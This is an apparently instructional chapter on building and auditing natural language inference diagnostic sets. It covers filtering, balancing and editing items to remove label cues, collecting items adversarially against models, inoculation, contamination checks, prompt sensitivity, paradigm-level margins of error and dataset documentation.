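When the premise and hypothesis are counted together, every number from 1 to 9 appears equally often under each label, so the z-test would not flag any of them. But a model given only the premise could score 75% by answering "entailment" for small numbers and "neutral" for large ones. Counting the premise and hypothesis separately reveals this cue, though it doubles the number of tests.

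## Removing cues by filtering, balancing and rewriting

When a template causes a cue, as with the numbers of years in JAMP, the dataset's maker can change the template and generate the items again. For each premise number, the program could produce one hypothesis with the next number up (an entailment) and one with the next number down (neutral). Neither sentence alone would then be enough to predict the label, except for a few numbers at the ends of the range. However, the set would no longer test numbers that are far apart.

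Items that people wrote are harder to repair. The dataset's maker can delete some, reweight them, edit them or collect new ones, but each of these can change what the dataset tests.

### Filtering with AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes the items that simple classifiers find easiest. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

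1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data, then set that tenth aside for good.
2. Use the trained model to convert every other item into a list of numbers.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on 50,000 of these items and let it label the rest. Do this 64 times with different random selections.
4. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were right, ignoring classifiers that had the item in their training data.
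5. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75.

The first step alone uses a large share of a small dataset. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for it. The advantage of the method is that nobody has to know the cues in advance.

| | Original SNLI | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
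| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering kept only 92,000 of the 550,000 training items. The smaller size explains little of RoBERTa's drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 items. Some of the hypothesis-only score of 48.5% may come from guessing the most common label, because the remaining items include many more neutral pairs than contradictions.

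The ten-point drop for people is a bad sign, and the examples that Le Bras and colleagues print suggest two reasons for it. AFLite deleted the pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles", which is a valid but easy entailment. It kept a pair in which an older gentleman is speaking at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". That pair is labeled neutral, which many readers would dispute. Classifiers often fail to predict wrong labels, so a filter that removes predictable examples tends to keep mislabeled ones.

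Filtering improved SNLI as training data. On HANS pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, RoBERTa scored 46% after training on 182,000 filtered items, 28% after training on all of SNLI, and 20% after training on 182,000 items chosen at random. This is a good reason to filter training data, but it doesn't show that the filtered items make a better test.

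### Filtering with Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues published a more targeted filter, Audit-Prune, in September 2026. It removes only the cues that their six-feature audit measures, such as the number of negations and the number of words. It works on pairs, each with a true and a false answer to the same question:

1. Fit the audit's classifier to all the pairs and compute its AUC.
2. For each pair and each feature, measure the gap between the true and the false answer. If the gap has the same direction as the average gap in the dataset, multiply its size by the weight the classifier gives that feature. The pair's score is the sum of these products.
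3. Delete the pair with the highest score and refit the classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit, here 0.53.
5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the limit. Continue until no more can.

True answers in TruthfulQA tend to contain more negations than false ones, so a pair with two negations in the true answer and none in the false one gets a high score. A pair with the opposite pattern gets no points for that feature.

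Audit-Prune reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. The last step accounts for 89 of the surviving pairs. When Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite to cut the dataset to the same size, the AUC was 0.603. They say this difference is unsurprising because Audit-Prune targets exactly the features that the AUC measures. AFLite may have removed other cues that the audit can't detect.

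A better test is whether a classifier relies less on misleading cues after training on the cleaned data. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the style of a typical true one, with negations, hedging and extra length, and checked the pairs against written sources. Of nine classifiers built on language models, five did significantly better on these pairs after training on the cleaned set than after training on the full one. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 27% to 45%. Guessing would score 50%, so it probably still relied on some misleading cue.

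In an NLI dataset, a pair could be an entailed and a non-entailed hypothesis for the same premise. If the items belong to paradigms, the filter should delete whole paradigms so that no target loses its controls.

### Balancing by deletion or by weight

A simpler filter deletes every item that contains a suspicious phrase. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) listed short patterns in SNLI's hypotheses that go with one label, such as "bed" at the end of a sentence, which usually signals a contradiction. They deleted the training items that contained these patterns and compared the remaining set with a random sample of the same size. Test items are "easy" if all their patterns point to the right label and "hard" if all of them point to a wrong one. The scores are for InferSent, an older model.

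| Delete patterns that have one label more than | Training items left | Gap between easy and hard items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 43.8% | 25 points (random sample: 41) | 80.9% (random sample: 82.8%) |
| 50% of the time | 4.0% | 9 points (random sample: 45) | 66.9% (random sample: 76.4%) |

Even the strictest version left a gap, and filtering at the same rate would shrink a diagnostic set of 1,000 items to 40. Deletion also fails for the strongest cues. In SNLI, 99.7% of hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, so balancing the word by deletion would remove it almost entirely, as Gardner and colleagues point out. Balancing it requires writing new items in which "nobody" appears with other labels. For example, the premise "The room is empty" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is in the room".

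Weighting keeps all the items. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) estimates the probability of each item's label given only its hypothesis, and weights the item by 1 divided by that probability. Suppose "sleeping" appears in 100 hypotheses, 90 of them contradictions and 10 entailments. Each contradiction is weighted 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each entailment 1/0.1, or 10. Both labels then have a total weight of 100, so the word no longer predicts the label.

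Zhang and colleagues used the weights for training. Weighted training with slightly smoothed estimates lowered their model's accuracy on SNLI from 87% to 79% and raised it by less than a point on each of two datasets made by a different method. Weighted training on MultiNLI raised accuracy on one of these datasets by seven points.

A dataset maker could also use such weights to score models on a finished test, but weighting makes the scores less precise. In the "sleeping" example, ten items carry half the total weight, so the weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted score on 36 items.

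### Editing the items

Editing can stop a cue from predicting the label without shrinking the dataset. To build a contrast set, experts make small changes to existing test items, usually so that the label changes, and keep the originals for comparison. Counterfactual editing is similar, except that people typically receive an item and a new label and revise the text to fit. Someone has to check the new labels in both cases, whereas filtering keeps items that people have already checked.

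Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits remove the association between a word and a label. Take a set with two equally common labels, in which 80% of the items containing "outdoors" are entailments. Editors change other parts of these items, and a share s of the edits changes the label. If s doesn't depend on the original label, the share of entailments among the edited items is

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s.

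If the edits never change the label, the share stays at 80%. If they always change it, the share falls to 20%, and the cue predicts the opposite label just as strongly. The share reaches 50% only when half the edits change the label (s = ½). Their general result has two other solutions, starting with unbiased data or adding or removing every word in every item, but neither is much use to an editor. By the same reasoning, when a dataset has three labels, the edited items from each original label must be split equally among all three.

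The condition applies to the edited items on their own. If the maker also keeps the originals and every edit changes the label, "outdoors" is again balanced across the combined set. This works only for words that the editors leave in place. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" to make a positive film review negative changes the word along with the label, so "awful" still predicts a negative review.

This appears to have happened in one of the two sets that Gardner and colleagues examined. In edited film reviews, where every edit changed the label, words predicted the label about as well as in the originals. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, 43% of the edits for the median word changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly associated with the label. Their proof assumes that whether an edit changes the label doesn't depend on which words it changes.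 They admit this isn't realistic for human editors and offer the result as a guideline.

For presupposition, the dependence test already supplies edits that keep the label (adding or removing "not") and edits that change it (removing the trigger). Mixing them also helps to prevent a new cue in which every edited premise has the same label.

### Collecting items against a model

If the old items are beyond repair, the maker can ask people for new ones that a model can't solve. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this in three rounds:

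1. A crowd worker receives a passage and a label, and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. A model labels the pair, and the worker sees how probable the model considers each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the others.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement between them.
4. Confirmed errors supply the development and test items. The training data also includes pairs that the model got right.
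5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start the next round.

The first round used BERT, and later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error was 18% in the first round, about 8% in the second and about 9% in the third.

| RoBERTa's training data and input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets and Adversarial NLI, both sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
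| The same data, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

Guessing would score 33%. The last row shows that the hypothesis cues from SNLI and MultiNLI no longer worked on the new items. But a model also trained on Adversarial NLI's own training data scored 10 to 16 points above chance without the premise, so the workers had left new cues. Nie and colleagues suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation. Workers can fool a model without avoiding cues. For example, if the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, a worker can easily fool it by putting "not" in an entailment.

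In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the premise than with the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difficulty of the test items, because the same training data worked well on MultiNLI. They may be right, but RoBERTa's score on those rounds is poor evidence that it can reason from a premise to a hypothesis.

### Objections to testing on a model's failures

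Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that selecting items a model gets wrong can remove phenomena that the task requires but the model already handles. They add that this selection favors new models that are different, whether or not they are better.

Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 items right, and the dataset's maker keeps only the 100 it got wrong. Model B gets 850 of the original items right, including 70 of those 100. On the filtered set, B scores 70% and A scores 0%, although A was more accurate on the full set. The maker deleted most of the items that B got wrong.

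Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI. The RoBERTa model that workers tried to fool in the third round scored 20% on that round's test items, while BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 33%, although it was weaker than RoBERTa on both SNLI and MultiNLI.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered the evaluation items of four datasets with AFLite, using 18 different models in turn. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model usually did especially badly on items filtered with its own base model. The filters also kept too many items on which annotators disagreed. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since filtering MultiNLI with the strongest model left every model scoring at or below 45%, where a few items can change the order.

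Supporters of adversarial methods have partial answers. Nie and colleagues point out that their procedure works with any mixture of models and that new rounds can replace old ones. Phang and colleagues don't reject the approach, and Bowman and Dahl would keep it for occasional competitions between systems. For ordinary benchmarks, Bowman and Dahl prefer to improve how people write the items, and they cite a project that paid workers a bonus for avoiding overused words.

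Their first objection seems decisive for a diagnostic set. If a filter removes the presuppositions that models handle well, the remaining items can't measure how well models handle presupposition. Audit-Prune is less vulnerable to this objection because its classifier uses only six surface features. But one of them is the number of negations, which is part of the phenomenon in a set about negation, so the maker of such a set would have to leave that feature out.

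*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that datasets can't be fully balanced, because stronger models keep finding subtler correlations, and that trying to balance them fully can remove useful knowledge about the world. This is a strong argument against trying to balance a general training set word by word. Like Eisenstein's similar objection, it is weaker for a diagnostic set, whose maker needs to balance only the cues that let a model answer without making the named inference.

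### Checking what the repair removed

A filter can delete a subtype of the phenomenon even when it doesn't use information about subtypes. Suppose a presupposition set has 400 items in four conditions, with two labels. The word "didn't" occurs in all 100 negated premises and nowhere else, and 80 of those items are entailed. The z-test flags the word, and a filter deletes 60 of the entailed items to balance the word across the two labels.

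| Condition | Entailed / not entailed, before | Entailed / not entailed, after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Negated | 80 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Question | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Conditional | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Total | 200 / 200 | 140 / 200 |

"Didn't" is now balanced, but filtering has removed three quarters of the items that test whether a presupposition survives negation. A model that answers "not entailed" whenever "didn't" appears, and is otherwise perfect, would score 80% on the original set and 94% on the filtered one. Filtering would therefore make the weakness that the dataset is meant to detect harder to see.

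TruthfulQA lost items unevenly too. Audit-Prune kept 60% of the pairs overall and at least one in every category, which Namjoo and colleagues describe as broad pruning. But it kept only 1 of 10 pairs about politics, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 6 of 22 about superstitions, while keeping all 11 about confused locations. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. With only one politics pair left, a score on the cleaned set is very little evidence of how a model handles political misconceptions.

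After any repair, the maker should:

1. Count the items again by condition and label, and compare each count with a minimum set in advance. With 20 items, a score can be off by about 22 points either way, compared with 11 points for 80 items. If the items have no condition labels, people can tag them afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did for Adversarial NLI.
2. Repeat the audits on the repaired set, including at least one that the filter didn't use. In the example, always answering "not entailed" now scores 59% instead of 50%, which a new majority-class baseline would reveal.
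3. Have people relabel a sample of the surviving items, in case the filter kept a large share of mistakes.
4. Fill any gaps with new items, then run the first three checks again.

In the invented set, the maker could restore the 60 deleted items and add 60 non-entailed ones with "didn't", such as the premise "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and the hypothesis "Jo has a dog". Adding 20 entailed items to each of the other three conditions would balance the labels in all four conditions. This requires 120 new items but keeps all 80 tests of presupposition under negation.

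## Working out what a model's score on the set shows

Even on a carefully built and repaired set, a low score has more than one possible cause. The model may never have trained on sentences like these, in which case a few examples could fix the problem, or it may be unable to learn the inference.

### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to separate these causes. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. The method has three steps:

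1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset such as MultiNLI. Test it on held-out items from that dataset and on the diagnostic set, where it usually scores much lower.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small part of the diagnostic set. Stop when its accuracy on the ordinary development items hasn't improved for five passes through the new data.
3. Test it on the rest of both sets again, and repeat with different numbers of examples.

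Liu and colleagues applied this to five stress tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). Three of them add a pointless phrase to MultiNLI items without changing the label. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length mismatch test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.

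| After fine-tuning | Likely explanation | Stress tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnostic score rises and the ordinary score holds | The original training data lacked such items | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model can't adapt | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The ordinary score falls | The two sets conflict, for instance in their label proportions or cues | Numerical reasoning |

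The models were ESIM and Decomposable Attention, two of those that later did badly on HANS. For ESIM, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training data, closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. ESIM may not have learned anything about negation, because ignoring a fixed phrase at the end of the hypothesis would have been enough.

The second result applies only to the models tested. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) found that newer models did almost as well on length mismatch as on ordinary items, although added negations still caused errors. ESIM's gap on length mismatch was only 2.5%, so newer models had little room to reduce it.

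Numerical reasoning is the most instructive case. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, which is implausibly few for learning arithmetic, and its MultiNLI score fell substantially. Liu and colleagues then found three rules that label 82% of the 7,596 items correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (1,235 items, all correct).
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" (2,532 of 2,664 correct).
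3. Otherwise, answer "entailment" (2,466 of 3,697 correct).

A fast recovery can therefore mean that the diagnostic set contains a cue. The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. In the antonym stress test, for example, every item is a contradiction, so fine-tuning on it would only teach a model to always answer "contradiction".

### Testing on a set built differently

A model can learn how one set is built without learning the phenomenon. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) examined this with two large sets, each generated from about 30 sentence templates. One covered dative alternation, the swap between "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy". The other covered comparing numbers, where, for example, "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" entails "My marriage lasted more than 2 years".

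BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 51% on the first set and 40% on the second. Fine-tuning raised both scores greatly, even on templates that BERT hadn't seen, so inoculation alone would have pointed to a gap in MultiNLI. Rozen and colleagues then changed one thing at a time between the training and test items:

| Phenomenon | Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dative alternation | A new verb in the same templates | Similar accuracy |
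| Dative alternation | Trained on simple sentences, tested on complex ones | Lower accuracy than after training on complex sentences |
| Numbers | Simpler or more complex sentences | At most 3.2% difference after 3,000 examples |
| Numbers | Trained on 30–49, tested on 60–79 or 200–299 | Under 70%, even after 20,000 examples |

The last row reverses the earlier conclusion about numbers. BERT had probably memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare, and a test set with the same range of numbers would not have revealed this.

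The dative result is less clear than it looks because the set's contradictions are odd. In one pair labelled a contradiction, the premise is that some allies promised to lend Italy some of their land, and the hypothesis is that they promised "to lend Italy". Many readers would call that pair neutral, so BERT may have partly learned the set's own labelling convention.

Training that corrects a model's errors on one direction of monotonicity inference can add some errors on the other. On the test set by Yanaka and colleagues, BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7% of the upward items right but only 22.8% of the downward ones. A shortage of downward examples is a likely cause, since they found just 77 in MultiNLI's training set. When they added HELP, a generated training set with nearly three times as many downward items as upward ones, the downward score rose to 70.3% and the upward score fell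 only to 76.0%.

Further tests suggest that BERT's apparent success came mostly from following whichever direction was more common in its training data. When BERT trained only on upward items, it improved on those and got worse on downward ones. Training only on downward items had the opposite effect. With mixed training sets of 5,000 items, BERT scored higher on downward items than on upward ones once more than half of the training items were downward.

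Adding HELP also lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 28.7% on 240 items like "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", a drop that doesn't show up in the overall score. In that sentence, the effects of "every" and "not" cancel out, so "tall man" can become "man". BERT gave the same answers when Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", even though the change reverses the direction of entailment.

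Someone inoculating a model with possessive presuppositions should therefore test it afterwards on several groups of items. If the fine-tuning items were negated template sentences, these could be the same templates with new nouns, passages from real text, questions and conditionals, and the control items. If the model's score rose only on the first group, that would mean it had learned the template.

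### When nobody trains the model on the task

Researchers who test a large language model by prompting often don't know what it was trained on. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that a model may rank higher just because it has had more exposure to the task. Train-before-test, a method related to inoculation, addresses this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. The same paper notes that, for reasoning tasks, the result can depend heavily on the choice of training data.

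Older results are a poor guide to how current models generalise. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) concludes that language models do well on NLI items like those they trained on, but quickly get worse on others. He draws on studies from 2019 to 2024, and the large declines they report are for BERT. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, from November 2026, eight large models scored 93–98% on new items written to avoid the best-known cues. These items were ordinary and fairly easy, so the result doesn't show that the models would do equally well on presupposition or monotonicity.

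### Contamination

A prompted model may have seen the test items in its training data. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a report of contamination levels from 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. You can check this directly by searching the training data for long strings of words from the test, but *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that this requires access to all the data and can miss reworded copies.

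Indirect checks are harder to interpret. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Qwen3.8-27B had to guess a hidden word in each item. It got 43–70% exactly right on sentence-pair tasks, but most of these words also appeared in the other sentence, so the result may not show memorisation. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model got 23–35% right. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) also reports both false positives and false negatives in contamination tests that show a model part of an item.

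Finding a premise in the training data also doesn't mean the model saw the whole item. The same study searched the public training data of an earlier version of OLMo, an open model. It found over 70% of the premises in Adversarial NLI's first two rounds, which use Wikipedia passages, compared with 21% for MultiNLI. But it found only 1–4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset.

The study's main question was why models do so well on MultiNLI after someone deletes all the nouns. They might remember the items, or they might use cues in the remaining words. It measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

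R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

Models didn't keep more of their score on items whose premises were in the training data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to by chance.

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the eight models could have memorised, because the items use text from after September 1, 2026. When nouns were removed, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style, but 37–57% on items without the usual cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed negation words, the seven models tested kept less on the MultiNLI-style items. These results support cues rather than memorisation as the explanation, although most of the new items had only one human label, and the hosted models may still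 have memorised parts of MultiNLI itself.

New items are also the best control for contamination in a diagnostic set. They need new sentence patterns as well as new nouns, because a model could have learned a published template. Testing an older model that finished training before the set came out helps show whether the new items are harder. If the older model scores 78% on the published items and 77% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 92% and 84%, the recent model's drop is probably due to contamination.

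### Wording and answer format

Small changes to a prompt can determine whether a model appears to handle NLI. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models with up to 15 worked examples in the prompt. On MultiNLI, Phi-4-mini's predictions collapsed with five or fewer examples, and with only one it gave nearly every item the same label. With 15, it scored 81%, about the same as the best model in the study.

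The label of a single example also affected how often a model gave each label. With one entailment example, 0.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers would have had to change for its label counts to match the true counts. With one neutral example, the figure was 29.6%. No single choice of example was best for every model.

Larger models can show a similar bias when the input is unusual. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items with their nouns removed, compared with 52% of intact ones. The study corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over the whole set before picking the highest. Suppose a model's average scores are 0.2 for entailment, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, and its scores on one item are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. The uncorrected answer is neutral, but the corrected answer is entailment, which is highest after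 the subtraction at +0.15.

With the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns, up from 22%. The correction is less suitable for a set like NOPE, where most labels are entailment, because it could remove a correct tendency to answer "entailment".

Some developers don't report the scores behind each answer, but anyone can vary the prompt. A reasonable control is to use several wordings, change the order of the answer options, and run the test with and without examples in the prompt. The report should give the range of scores, how often the model chose each label, and how many replies the scoring program couldn't read. Choosing the best prompt on the test items would inflate the score, so that choice needs separate items.

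### Judging the hypothesis by whether it is true

A model may also answer "entailment" because it classifies the hypothesis itself as true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three models whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never entailed the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had classified the hypothesis as true.

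In another experiment, they replaced the names in the original items without changing the labels. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the real entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55.3% with the names of other well-known people, places and things. Telling the models to ignore background knowledge made little difference.

McKenna and colleagues compared items where the truth of the hypothesis suggested the right label with items where it suggested the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, a difference that a single average would not have shown.

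These models are long out of date, but newer ones also use outside knowledge when they can. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* removed the evidence from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical test, and six models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone had found no cues, so the models were using legitimate knowledge of biology rather than inferring the answers from the evidence.

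The control is to cross the truth of the hypothesis with the label. For possessive presuppositions, four pairs are enough to show the design:

| Premise | Hypothesis | True in the world? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's king didn't speak. | Norway has a king. | Yes | entailment |
| Sweden's king didn't speak. | Norway has a king. | Yes | neutral |
| Norway's emperor didn't speak. | Norway has an emperor. | No | entailment |
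| Sweden's emperor didn't speak. | Norway has an emperor. | No | neutral |

A model that answers "entailment" for true hypotheses and "neutral" for false ones gets exactly half of these right. The instructions have to tell people and models to accept what the premise presupposes, since some would otherwise object that Norway has no emperor. Invented names such as "Jo" avoid the problem, but only the crossed design measures how much a model relies on world knowledge.

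McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that matters for monotonicity. With placeholders instead of names, the models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so this bias leads to the right answer when the premise is "Ada bought a MacBook" and the hypothesis is "Ada bought a laptop". It leads to the wrong answer when both sentences are negated, which is another reason to include both directions.

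### Margins of error for paradigms

Once the controls are in place, the maker needs to know how precise the score is. Suppose a model gets 170 of 200 items right, or 85%. If the items are independent, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049,

or about 5 points either way. But the items in a paradigm share their words, so a model that misreads one will often misread the others. Suppose the 200 items are 20 paradigms of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same paradigm. The variance is then larger by a factor of

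1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,

and the margin is √3.7 times as wide, or about 9.5 points. The set is only as informative as 54 independent items.

Adding conditions to each paradigm barely narrows the margin. With 100 items in each of the 20 paradigms and the same correlation, it would still be 8.7 points. Getting back to 5 points would take about 74 paradigms of 10 items each. Even that is enough only if the paradigms are independent, which is doubtful if they all come from two or three templates.

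Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so a simple alternative is to draw 20 paradigms at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and compute the model's accuracy on them. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these accuracies gives the range. To compare two models, the maker can do the same with the difference between their scores in each paradigm, because both models answered the same items.

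*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the standard formula for the margin of error is unreliable for small sets, whether the items are independent or grouped. If a model gets 20 out of 20 independent items right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 83% would also get all 20 right about once in 40 attempts. Exact or Bayesian intervals avoid this problem, but resampling doesn't, because every resample of a perfect result is also perfect.

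It is worth scoring whole paradigms as well as items, with a paradigm counting as right only if every item in it is. The same 85% can then look very different:

| How the 30 errors are spread | Items right | Paradigms right |
|---|---|---|
| One or two in every paradigm | 85% | 0 of 20 |
| At random | 85% | About 4 of 20 |
| Three paradigms entirely wrong | 85% | 17 of 20 |

The first pattern would suggest that the model always fails a particular condition, as DeBERTa did with double negation. The third would suggest trouble with certain words or sentences. A model that always chooses the same label also gets no credit under the paradigm score, unless that label is right throughout the paradigm.

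The main weakness of the paradigm score is that one wrong label makes a perfect model fail the whole paradigm. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would fail about 18% of 10-item paradigms. The score is also imprecise, since 4 paradigms right out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 8% to 42%. It is most useful alongside the item score and a breakdown by condition.

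### Comparing scores across tests

After scoring several models on the set, its maker can also look for convergent and discriminant evidence, as psychologists do. If the set tests presupposition, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other presupposition tests than with general ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of evidence across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks rank the models. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge generally agreed with each other, but often as much across concepts as within one, which a comparison of reasoning benchmarks alone would not have shown.

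Desai and colleagues found that similarity in format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as well as similarity in concept. When they compared benchmarks scored by another language model with all the others, the effect of concept disappeared. Two presupposition sets that use the same templates and answer options may therefore agree for reasons unrelated to presupposition. It is better to compare a template-based set with one that uses natural text, such as NOPE.

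They also checked whether individual benchmarks fit better with a different concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

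Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove the influence of general ability. With only a few tests, a partial correlation is a simple way to do that. If two presupposition sets have a correlation r with each other, and correlations a and b with a general test, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose the two sets correlate at 0.70. If each also correlates with the general test at 0.80, the correlation that remains after controlling for the general test is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Most of the agreement came from some models being better overall. If each correlates with the general test at only 0.50, the remaining correlation is 0.60, which is much better evidence that the sets measure something in common.

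The maker of a new set can do this fairly easily, because Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores and the maker only needs to run some of the same models on the new set. A small number of models gives only a rough answer, though. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.87, and models from the same family aren't really independent.

The models' scores on the set must also differ enough to rank them. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model. If every model scores between 96% and 99% on a presupposition set, their ranking is mostly due to chance, and the maker needs to add harder items or test some weaker models.

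Agreement between tests can't reveal a cue that the tests share. If two presupposition sets both use a new name in every neutral hypothesis, a model that only compares names will do well on both, and the correlation will look like evidence that both sets measure presupposition. So the comparison is useful only after each set has passed its own checks for cues.

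## Documenting the dataset and the evidence for its suitability

The checks in the earlier sections help other researchers only if the dataset's maker publishes the results, including the unflattering ones. A paper rarely has room for all of them, so many makers also fill in a structured document with fixed headings. Several schemes exist for such documents, but most were designed for other purposes, so a maker can complete every field without addressing whether the items test the named phenomenon.

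### Forms that describe the data

Bender and Friedman (2018) introduced data statements in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* because they were worried about language technology that works badly for some groups of people or treats them unfairly. One of their examples is a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because it had learned from a large collection of text in which the word "Mexican" was associated with negative words. Psychologists and medical researchers routinely describe the people they study, but in surveys of two language technology conferences, 33–81% of papers didn't even name the language they studied.

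A data statement explains why the makers chose the texts, which variety of the language they are in, who wrote them and who labelled them. For annotators, Bender and Friedman ask for age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social position and training in linguistics. They also ask for a long version of the statement with the dataset and a summary of 60–100 words in every paper that uses it. The annotators' training can matter a lot in NLI, as the gap between linguists and crowd workers on HANS showed.

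The current version of the data statement has 17 parts, including limitations and maintenance. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) advise dataset makers, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, to start drafting before they collect any data, because people forget the reasons for their decisions. They also recommend having someone from outside the project interview the makers using the form. Makers should note in the statement any information that is unavailable.

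Datasheets take their name from the sheets that accompany electronic components. In *The Why and How of Dataset Creation*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues group a datasheet's questions under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The motivation questions are mainly meant to make creators state clearly why they built the dataset. Data Cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, summarise similar information for readers with different amounts of technical knowledge.

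### Forms that describe the test

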